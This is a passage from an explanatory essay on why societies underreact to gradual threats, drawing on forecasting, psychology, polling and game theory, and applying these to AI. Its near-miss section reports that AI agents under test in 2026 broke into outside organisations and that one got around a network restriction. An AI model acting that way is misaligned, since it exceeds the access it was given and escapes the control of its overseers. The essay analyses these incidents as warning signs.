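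### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Forecasting tournaments show what people expected before they knew the results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were specialists in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent forecasting record. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Both groups also doubted that language models would score as highly as they did on three other tests. Across all four results, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes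 an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. One surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, although they aren't fully independent, because progress on one test tends to go with progress on the others.

Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 60 times the actual amount. Exponential growth bias therefore cannot fully explain the errors about AI, because people who simply could not imagine rapid technological change should have underestimated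 climate technology too.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and continuing the current trend. This is the best evidence for reasoning from the past. But the institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. On most questions about catastrophes, assuming no change will seem very accurate until a catastrophe occurs.

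In a 2026 report on a newer panel, the institute said recent test results suggest that the panel's median expert is still substantially underestimating AI progress.

The tournament was less helpful about extinction. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives for participants to share their best arguments, barely moved either side. Short-term accuracy does little to show whom to believe, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between accuracy on the 38 questions and views about long-term risks. The specialists' better predictions of AI test scores count slightly in their favour, but predicting a test score is quite different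 from predicting extinction.

Larger surveys produce higher estimates, but these are open to similar doubts. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents put an even chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but when they were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. A 69-year gap between the answers to such similar questions suggests that the estimates do not reflect a settled calculation.

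Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They are right that these estimates, unlike an insurer's, do not rest on thousands of past accidents. But a government that ignores the estimates still has to make a judgement about the risk. If it spends nothing, it is treating the risk as small or the remedies as useless, and it has no more data for that than the people who put the risk at 3%.

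### Extrapolation by people who expect rapid change

People who predict rapid change also rely on the past. Someone who extends METR's doubling trend for two more years assumes, like the chicken, that a past pattern will continue, and needs to explain why it will.

Several things could stop this trend. Developers have kept up the pace partly by spending more on computing, and spending cannot outgrow the economy for ever. Power stations and chip factories also take years to build. Training may become harder as tasks grow longer. Narayanan argues that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as with code that either runs or crashes, and that originality and good judgement are much harder to check. A week-long project depends more on these than a ten-minute exercise does. Finally, people may decide to slow AI development, perhaps partly because a forecast frightened them. Jedlička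 criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out society's reactions, and the same criticism applies to extrapolating a trend.

People who expect progress to overcome these limits usually point to recursive self-improvement. This is a claim about causes rather than an extrapolation, because no past technology has done its own research. The early evidence is mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting studies. Two cases from one summer cannot show what later models will do, but they suggest that writing the code is not the only obstacle in AI research either.

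Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the *AI 2027* team, has a forecasting record that shows extrapolation can predict AI technology well. In 2021 he published a year-by-year account of what AI might look like up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most of the future, call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate. They add that his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he has conceded. They don't claim to do better themselves, and say that AI's social effects three to five years ahead are anyone's guess. This makes slow-onset threats hard to forecast, because the harm depends far more on how society uses AI than on how long a task the next model can complete.

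## Why gradual change draws little response

Even an accurate forecast of a slow harm may not move anyone to act. For example, a town's river might get a little dirtier every year. One resident has never seen it clean and thinks its colour is normal. Her neighbour knows it is getting worse but pictures the harm falling on other people, far in the future. The mayor intends to pay for a treatment plant but puts it off every year. A factory manager upstream has had three spills that killed no fish, and he has concluded that the river can absorb spills.

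These are examples of shifting baselines, psychological distance, discounting and misread near misses. People often confuse the four because each leaves the river dirty, but they need different remedies. Old photographs might persuade the resident, for instance, but not the mayor, who already knows how clean the river used to be.

### Shifting baselines

A **shifting baseline** occurs when people judge what is normal by recent experience and so miss long-run change. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the problem in 1995. He observed that each generation of researchers judged losses against the fish stocks they had known at the start of their careers, so the standard fell as the stocks shrank.

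In Mexico's Gulf of California, old fishers caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as young fishers did on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common there, although people who remembered those fish were still alive.

A baseline can also move within one person's memory. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly this happens with the weather, using 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with the local average for that week in the 1980s. People posted more about the weather when a cold season was unusually cold, but not where the unusual cold had returned for more than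 five years in a row. People seem to judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier. Hot, humid weather seemed to lose its novelty even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

People might stop mentioning the cold because they have bought better coats and no longer mind it. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, and the effect had not faded after five to ten years. People had apparently stopped being surprised without suffering any less. The study did not measure beliefs, however, and people can be very worried about climate change without tweeting about unusually warm weather.

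A moving baseline can hide a large change. Suppose a town warms by 0.04°C a year, and people compare each year with the weather five years earlier. The difference is 0.2°C after ten years and still 0.2°C after a hundred, although the town is by then 4°C hotter. People respond only to the speed of the warming, and 0.2°C is easily lost in the ordinary variation from year to year. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to projections for a century of high emissions, the typical year came out only slightly warmer than people would expect, and 26% of years came out cooler than expected.

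By the same arithmetic, shifting baselines should hide slow changes in AI much better than fast ones. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, this year's systems can handle tasks eight times as long as last year's, and even people whose baseline is only a year old would find that hard to overlook. But suppose the share of office workers who can write a report unaided falls by two percentage points a year. Someone who compares the present with two years ago sees a drop of only four points, however far the decline has already gone. New recruits who have never worked without a chatbot are in the same position as the young fishers. These figures are invented, because nobody seems to have measured how fast people's baselines for AI move, and the five-year figure for weather may not apply to other kinds of change.

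### Frogs and frozen lakes

Writers on slow threats often use a false story about frogs, in which a frog jumps out of boiling water but stays in cold water that is gradually heated to a boil. In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz reported that a frog whose brain he had removed sat still in slowly heated water, while an intact frog tried to get out. A few later experimenters claimed that intact frogs would stay if the heating was slow enough. But Victor Hutchison, a zoologist who studied how amphibians cope with heat, said in 2002 that a frog warmed by about 1°C a minute becomes more and more restless and leaves if it can. A frog dropped into boiling water would probably be too badly injured to jump.

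Moore and colleagues call their result a "boiling frog" effect, but unlike the frog in the story, the people they studied still felt the discomfort after they stopped mentioning it.

Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, sought a way to make gradual warming easier to notice. They told 799 people about an imaginary town with cold winters and a lake used for skating. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and half saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The graphs showed equally strong trends. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5, and people who saw the temperature graph rated it at 6.6. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, reports a difference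 of 0.40 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Records from five real lakes produced a similar gap.

Part of the reason is an illusion of sudden change. Both graphs changed at a constant rate, but in a second experiment 73% of people saw a sudden shift in the lake graph, compared with 56% for the temperature graph. Temperatures vary from year to year, so a slow rise can look like noise, whereas a run of winters without ice looks like a sudden change. Liu and colleagues built a statistical model that calculates the probability of a sudden change in each year, and it was also more likely to find one in the lake data. The graphs may therefore mislead even careful readers.

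A frozen lake also means people can skate, and they may care about that more than about a temperature. When the researchers relabelled the same either-or graph to show temperatures above or below 29°F, the label made some difference if the trend was faint but little if it was clear. Nobody knows the correct rating for the imaginary town, so the experiment cannot show whether the lake graph corrected an underreaction or caused an overreaction. Participants also saw 80 years of data at a glance, in a task that took about two minutes, which is not how people experience a changing climate.

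A more honest way to use the finding is to choose a threshold that matters in its own right and say in advance that crossing it is unacceptable. Liu and colleagues recommend something close to this. For AI, the threshold might be the point at which a government department could no longer pay benefits on time for a week with its AI systems switched off. A yearly yes-or-no answer on this would be easier to act on than a dependence index that rose by a point or two.

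A temperature record is also either broken or not, and it compares today with the whole past instead of the last few years, but records have only a limited effect. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* analyses 1,605 people's answers about how 2022 compared with earlier years. Each additional record-hot day where they lived raised their rating of the year's daytime heat by about 0.008 points on a five-point scale, so ten such days would add less than a tenth of a point. Record days had no significant effect on whether people believed in climate change.

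### Psychological distance

**Psychological distance** is how far away an event feels in time, space, likelihood or social relation. Unlike shifting baselines, which concern changes people have already lived through, it usually concerns events that have not happened yet. According to psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, people think about distant events in abstract terms and about near ones in concrete detail. For example, a woman who will move house next year thinks about a fresh start, but the day before the move she thinks about packing boxes. A slow threat is often distant in several of these ways, so the theory predicts that people will keep thinking about it in abstract terms.

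Research on climate change offers only mixed support for the idea that people do more about a threat when it feels closer. In a British survey that Alexa Spence and colleagues published in 2012, people who felt that climate change was close were generally more concerned about it. But people who expected serious effects in distant developing countries were also more prepared to act. Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues argued in 2023 that most people already see climate change as close. If so, perceived distance cannot be the main reason for inaction.

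*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most ambitious attempts to reduce distance. The system asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a policy failure affects them personally. It provides an opening scene and, whenever the writer pauses, suggests a few words that she can accept or ignore. In the first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the story was about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. In the second, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted an ordinary day. Some participants instead read an expert-written story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

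| Effect of the personalised story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with the experts' story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the experts' story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

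The stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed policy views much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. The experiments did not test that explanation directly. If it is right, personal stories about AI may change opinions less now than they would have before ChatGPT, because people have heard so much about it.

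The results for closeness are less surprising than they look, because one question asked whether participants could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them, just after they had spent six minutes imagining that. All the results came from questions participants answered immediately afterwards. The questions closest to measuring preparation, in the satellite experiment, asked about voting against politicians or measures that would cut security funding. Stated intentions to do so rose by 0.41 standard deviations compared with the experts' story. Some participants also became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about policy. A system like this could make an invented danger feel just as close, so a feeling of closeness is not evidence that a danger is real.

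Wiggins (2026), who writes about the psychology of investing, applies the idea of distance to AI in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* He imagines a new kind of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and thinks most people would hold off. Similar estimates for AI cause little alarm, he argues, because nuclear power brings disasters to mind while AI mostly brings to mind a useful assistant. He offers no data to support this opinion. He also acknowledges that many people are calm because they don't believe the estimates. Someone who thinks a risk is tiny has no reason to feel that it is close.

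### Putting things off

The mayor in the opening example feels no distance from the problem and still does nothing. **Discounting** means giving a future cost or benefit less weight than a present one. If the mayor discounts at a constant rate, such as 3% a year, she won't change her mind about whether the treatment plant is worth the money just because the bill gets nearer.

Under **hyperbolic discounting**, value falls steeply over the first few years of delay and more slowly after that, and a plan can then come undone. A common formula is

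value = amount / (1 + *k* × years),

where a larger *k* means more impatience. Suppose that *k* is 0.25 and that a measure costing 10 would prevent a loss of 30 ten years after the city pays for it. The city makes its plan five years before payment is due.

| Years until payment | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present value of the cost | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
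| Present value of the loss prevented | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.6 |

Five years before payment, the measure looks clearly worthwhile, with the benefit valued at 6.3 and the cost at 4.4. A year before payment the two values are equal, and when payment is due the cost of 10 outweighs a benefit of 8.6, although the city has learned nothing new. If it then postpones the measure for another five years, the plan looks attractive again, and the city can keep postponing indefinitely while sincerely intending to act. This can't happen with constant discounting, because the measure is worthwhile throughout at any rate below about 11.6% a year and never worthwhile at any higher rate.

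People's stated preferences look roughly hyperbolic. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked students how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. Their typical answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, which imply annual interest rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. The samples were small and the money was hypothetical, but many later experiments have also found that the implied rate declines as the delay grows.

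A declining discount rate can be sensible. In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that the formula above can describe a rational person who does not know how likely a promised benefit is to fall through in any given year. But such a person should become more confident each year the benefit remains on offer. In the example, *k* would have fallen from 0.25 to about 0.11 by the time the bill arrived, the prevented loss would be worth about 14, and she would pay. Her reversal at the last moment is therefore evidence of bias, though a high discount rate alone would not be.

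Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a similar pattern among donors to the AI safety institute he helped found. People who gave one year usually gave again the next, while people who planned to give "next year" were often still planning to a year later. He gives no figures, and he adds that some students who said "later" did start giving once they had jobs. He expects researchers who postpone work on AI safety until they understand AI better to give the same reason for waiting after another year of progress. He advises them to spend a couple of hours every six months working out the best plan they can and then to publish it, because they would be embarrassed to publish a lazy one.

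Because the reversal comes late, people can protect a plan by committing to it early. Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi applied this idea in a pension scheme that asked workers to save part of their *future* pay rises. At the first company to try it, those who joined raised their saving from 3.5% of pay to 13.6% in 40 months, though they had chosen to join, so the scheme may not account for all of the increase. A government could similarly pass a law on AI that takes effect in three years, but it could also repeal the law as the date approached. A mayor who will have left office before the benefit arrives also has a reason to delay that is unrelated to how she discounts.

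### Near misses

A **near miss** is an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not. In 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published experiments on what people learn from near misses. Participants judged the manager of an uncrewed space mission that succeeded, failed because of a flaw, or had the same flaw but escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager nearly as highly as the successful one and well above the one who failed, although the lucky and failed managers had made the same decisions.

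In another experiment, participants decided whether a rover on Mars should drive on through bad weather. All of them knew the probability that the weather would wreck it. Those who also heard that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive on. Since they already knew the probability, the earlier luck should have made no difference.

Outside the laboratory, people usually don't know the probability of disaster, so a near miss is some evidence of safety, as are four years without an AI catastrophe. The factory manager can reasonably worry a little less after three harmless spills, but they don't prove that the factory is safe, and they also show how often its equipment leaks.

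In 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that *did not happen*, and more when they saw it as a disaster that *almost happened*. This held for decisions about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the same problem in a whole organisation, NASA. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she coined the phrase **normalisation of deviance** for the process in which people depart from their own safety standard, nothing bad happens, and they gradually come to accept the departure. The design of the space shuttle's booster rockets allowed for no damage to the rubber seals. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, concluded there was enough margin to fly safely, and began to treat limited damage as an accepted risk. When they found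 worse damage on later flights, they did more analysis and widened the limits. In January 1986 the seals failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan found that the engineers had mostly followed the rules, and that each decision looked reasonable given the one before. This differs from a shifting baseline because NASA had a written standard and its staff deliberately revised it.

These ideas apply to several incidents in 2026, when AI agents being tested reached the systems of real organisations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, and in September it disclosed another incident. Also in September, an agent that OpenAI was training got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The intrusions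 did some harm, so they were near misses only with respect to much worse outcomes.

OpenAI and Anthropic each understood what their agents had done only after the agents had finished. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, and Anthropic disclosed its incidents more than three months after the earliest of the tests. These delays make it less reassuring that the companies found all the problems described here and that nobody reported serious lasting damage.

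It is too early to tell whether AI companies are normalising such incidents. OpenAI paused some of its training after both the July and the September incidents, which suggests that it did not consider them normal. But NASA's engineers also took each case of damage seriously, and the fatal launch came only after more than four years and 24 flights. A better sign will be whether companies still hold that an agent under test must never reach outside systems. If they start to accept a few intrusions that they contain quickly, their standard will have shifted in the way Vaughan described.

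### Whether anything will serve as a fire alarm

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that no warning before AGI itself will be clear enough to make everyone act, although some people who accept that gradual change is easy to ignore still expect one. He compared such a warning to a fire alarm. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, he wrote, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm rings, everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected the evidence about AI to remain open to argument until AGI arrives.

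Yudkowsky argued, partly from history, that a technology can feel as remote two years before it arrives as it does fifty years before. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. If the people closest to an invention can be so wrong, Yudkowsky argued, everyone else will be even less able to see it coming, because the date depends on what the best-informed people know. He picked two striking cases, but he conceded that others had said "fifty years" and been right.

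He also argued that people can explain away any milestone. The first impressive tasks that machines manage tend to be ones that turn out easier than people thought, as chess did, so people who explain them away will often be right. One reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one, where the expected wait is always twenty rolls, even just before the last roll. But AI research is not much like rolling a die, because researchers can measure their progress, however imperfectly.

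A milestone could still work as an alarm if people agreed in advance on what it meant. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives the example of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would count if people widely agreed beforehand that human-level reasoning would soon follow. It contrasts this with a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. AI reached gold-medal level in 2025, but people had not agreed beforehand that this would be a sign of human-level reasoning soon. The intrusions of 2026 are much closer to warning shots. They are good evidence that developers did not fully control their agents, but little evidence of how near AGI is.

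Grace (2021), a researcher who surveys AI experts about the future, disputed this whole picture in a reply called *Beyond fire alarms*. She pointed out that people often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke-filled-room experiment, people stayed where they were while an alarm rang if their companions stayed calm. Her other evidence, including a month of tweets about people sitting through alarms at airports and hospitals, was thinner, but her main point does not depend on it. She argued that societies rarely get a single signal that makes concern respectable. Instead, evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and a few people risk embarrassment early, which makes it easier for others to follow. Grace agreed that fear of looking silly slows this process, perhaps badly, but she thought it only reduces action and does not prevent it.

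Events up to autumn 2026 support each of them on a different point. Yudkowsky was right that there would still be no agreement that AGI is near. Some technology executives claim that it has arrived, while the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed that spring, put it at 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that it comes this century.

He was less accurate about embarrassment. He imagined that in the last years before AGI, the heads of major AI laboratories would still be writing articles against alarm. But in September 2026 Amodei publicly called for a slower pace and Altman agreed, so worrying about AI is now respectable. This change followed years of test results, warnings and incidents, much as Grace described, and no single event caused it.

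Yudkowsky called his sketch implausibly specific, and he allowed that open concern might become acceptable very shortly before the end. That makes his claim hard to refute, because only later events can show whether 2026 was shortly before the end. He also set a high standard for an alarm by requiring a sign that "everyone knows and agrees on". Hardly any danger has produced such a sign, and societies eventually dealt with many dangers without one.

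His more useful challenge is to people who say they will act later. He wrote that if astronomers knew aliens would land in thirty years, anyone who proposed to do nothing yet should have a schedule showing what to start and when. Few people waiting for a clearer sign from AI have written down what that sign would be or what they would do when it came. Even a perfect alarm for AGI might not help against gradual disempowerment, which could be well advanced before any system met an agreed definition of AGI.

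## Why public concern does not become preparation

Many people who have made no preparations for AI are worried about it. Most adults in the United States say they are worried, and most already said so before the incidents of summer 2026. Something other than a lack of concern must explain why so little of this worry has led to action.

### What Americans tell pollsters

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only 45% said the same about competing with China, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 64'ü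 yapay zekanın çok hızlı geliştiğini düşünüyor*.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

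Most of the public concern about AI clearly predates the incidents. In February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and in early May 71% gave a similar answer to YouGov (2026). The September figure was no higher, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime. Pollsters word their questions differently, so a gap of a few points means little. Over longer periods, concern has grown slowly. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried in December 2025, up seven points in two years. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found 66% in favour of more regulation in October,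 up six points since the previous December.

A gap between the parties may be opening. Around the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In the later AP-NORC poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. President Trump had argued against slowing down in the weeks before the AP-NORC poll, and some Republicans may have adopted his view. The questions also differed between the polls, which could account for the change.

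It is harder to tell how much the issue matters to voters. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to give AI priority, but still rank it below inflation and the economy. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cited an exit poll from the November midterm elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, someone angry about a data center's effect on her electricity bill would have given the same answer as someone afraid of losing control of AI.

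*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, argues that the concern is shallow, and points out that AI was missing from the 16 national worries in a March 2026 Gallup survey. But Gallup chose the worries that people rated and did not include AI, so the survey doesn't show how they would have ranked it.

### What an answer commits a person to

Pollsters rarely ask people whether they would give anything up for AI safety. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development. This question mentions a drawback, but it would fall mostly on the companies. Nobody asked respondents whether they would pay $200 more a year in tax, or wait longer for a medicine that AI might help discover.

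Economists have measured how much people exaggerate what they would pay when they don't have to pay it. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) compared hypothetical and real payments across 28 studies and found that the median hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one, though a few studies found far larger gaps. Stated support is therefore inflated, but some of it is usually real. The polls on AI don't include a price, so nobody can work out how much support would remain if people had to pay.

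People who worry about AI also disagree about what to do, so a legislator who wanted to follow public opinion could learn from polls that she should act, but not which policy to choose. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Limits on who can use a model would help with misuse but do little about an agent that escapes from its developer. Voters in the Fox News poll split almost evenly over whether the technology industry, state governments or Congress should oversee AI, and in the AP-NORC poll 39% trusted neither party on the issue.

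People who know what they want done about AI may still have good reason not to protest. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job, told the Associated Press that there was nothing he could do to control AI. He is nearly right about his own influence. A protest would cost him a day's pay whether or not it worked, and if others won safer AI without him, he would benefit anyway. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups often fail to pursue a shared interest for this reason. His argument could help explain why only about 300 people joined a march past AI companies' offices in London in February 2026, which the organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. Olson's problem would keep even sincerely worried people at home, which weakens SmarterArticles' reading of the small turnout as a sign that people's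 fears are not very deep.

People did act when the decision was local and they only had to vote. In November 2026, voters passed more than 40 measures restricting data centers. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of these were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Some communities will give up tax revenue and construction jobs because of the measures, whereas answering a poll requires no such sacrifice. But a company can build the same data center elsewhere and train the same model in it, so the measures do more to keep data centers out of particular towns than to protect anyone from AI.

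### The smoke-filled room

Seeing other people stay calm can also keep someone from acting on a danger. In the smoke experiment that Yudkowsky cited, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968) had male students at Columbia University fill in a questionnaire while smoke came through a vent in the wall. Of the 24 students who were alone, half reported the smoke within two minutes of noticing it, and 75% reported it eventually. Only one of the ten who sat with two calm actors did. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and went on writing.

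In a further version, all three people in the room were real participants, and nobody had told them to look calm. If each had behaved as he would have alone, somebody should have reported the smoke in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³), but somebody did so in only three of the eight. Each participant seems to have hidden his own uncertainty while he checked the others' faces, and to have seen no alarm because they were hiding theirs too. Those who stayed put had decided that the smoke was steam, vapour from the air conditioning or, in two cases, a truth gas. Almost all of them denied that the other people had influenced them, so a survey would probably have missed the effect.

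The smoke experiment used small groups, and the effect of bystanders may be weaker when the danger is real. Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined studies with more than 7,000 participants and found that bystanders discouraged helping, but less so in dangerous emergencies than in harmless ones. People in the smoke experiment also had only minutes to compare impressions, whereas the public has had years to discuss AI.

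The students' situation resembles **pluralistic ignorance**, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but believe that most of the others do not. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues (2022) found a clear case in climate policy, where between 66% and 80% of Americans supported major measures but on average people guessed that only 37% to 43% did. People who make that mistake may keep quiet because they expect to be in a minority, and their silence then misleads others.

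Something similar could easily happen with AI. People see one another using chatbots at work every day but seldom see one another worrying. To show that it does happen, pollsters would have to ask people both what they think about AI and what they believe others think, and no major poll appears to have published that comparison. SmarterArticles describes the nearest result, from a mid-September survey by POLITICO and the polling firm Public First. About half of Americans thought that the AI leaders issuing warnings believed them, and the rest doubted their sincerity or weren't sure. A warning is easier to ignore when the person giving it may be advertising his product. But distrusting a few executives is different from misjudging what most people think. News outlets have also reported for years that most people are worried, which should make pluralistic ignorance hard to sustain among the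 public.

Fear of speaking first is a more plausible explanation inside the companies, where speaking up can damage a career. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and told the BBC that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened" and that some were quietly making plans to protect themselves. The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill everyone. Others joined in over the following week, as one would expect if they had been waiting for someone else to speak. But several of them had said much the same before, including Elon Musk, who warned of "civilization destruction" in 2023. By 2026 the leaders of these companies knew about one another's fears and were still competing.

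### What voters reward

Elected officials can act before the public demands it, but they need votes. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. They found that the president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but they detected no gain where it had spent more on preparation.

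Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 in later damage. Presidents nevertheless won votes only for relief spending. Government spending followed the same pattern, with about $3 billion a year for relief and under $200 million for preparation. These estimates come from past budgets and elections rather than an experiment, so other differences between counties may have affected them.

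The voters in this study may have been acting rationally. Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2019) showed with a mathematical model that a rational voter might reward relief over prevention because she can see that relief was needed. When a politician spends money to prevent a disaster, she cannot easily tell whether he is being careful or directing money to his friends. This problem is worse for AI than for floods, because a county can use flood records to estimate roughly what a levee is worth, but no comparable records exist for the loss of control over AI.

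The 2026 midterms are some evidence that voters can reward action on AI before a disaster. Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigns in which data centers were a prominent issue. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development had struggled to turn their spending into victories. But data centers already affect the people who live near them, so a candidate who promises to stop one is offering relief as much as prevention. Healy and Malhotra's result may therefore still hold for slower, less visible risks. The 2028 elections will be a better test if some members of Congress have by then voted for safety rules whose benefits nobody can yet see.

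### Two companies that would both rather slow down

Competition can prevent preparation even if everyone involved understands the danger and wants to avoid it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two AI companies share a market worth 100. If both hold back, they split it evenly and face a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves them with nothing, so each can expect 45 (50 × 0.9). If both race, they still split it evenly, but the chance of catastrophe is 40%, so each can expect 30. If only one races, it takes 80 and leaves 20 to its rival, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%, so the racer can expect 64 and its rival 16. Each company can therefore expect more by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, each can expect less than if both had held back.

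| | Beta holds back | Beta races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha holds back** | 45, 45 | 16, 64 |
| **Alpha races** | 64, 16 | 30, 30 |

Both companies would rather hold back together than race together. But if Beta holds back, Alpha gets 64 by racing and 45 by holding back. If Beta races, Alpha gets 30 by racing and 16 by holding back. Alpha therefore races whatever it expects Beta to do, and Beta reasons the same way. Both end up with 30, even though neither has underestimated the risk or discounted the future. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

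A penalty could stop the race. If racing brought a fine of 20, Alpha would do better by holding back whatever its rival did. It would get 45 instead of 44 if the rival held back, and 16 instead of 10 if the rival raced. Both companies would then hold back, and neither would pay the fine.

A greater danger could also change their decision. Suppose that one company racing creates a 50% chance of catastrophe, and both racing creates a 60% chance. Racing alone is then worth 40 (80 × 0.5), so Alpha prefers to hold back as long as Beta does. If Beta races, Alpha still does better by racing, with 20 instead of 10. In this version a fine is unnecessary, but each company has to be confident that the other is holding back. Outside inspectors might be enough to give them that confidence.

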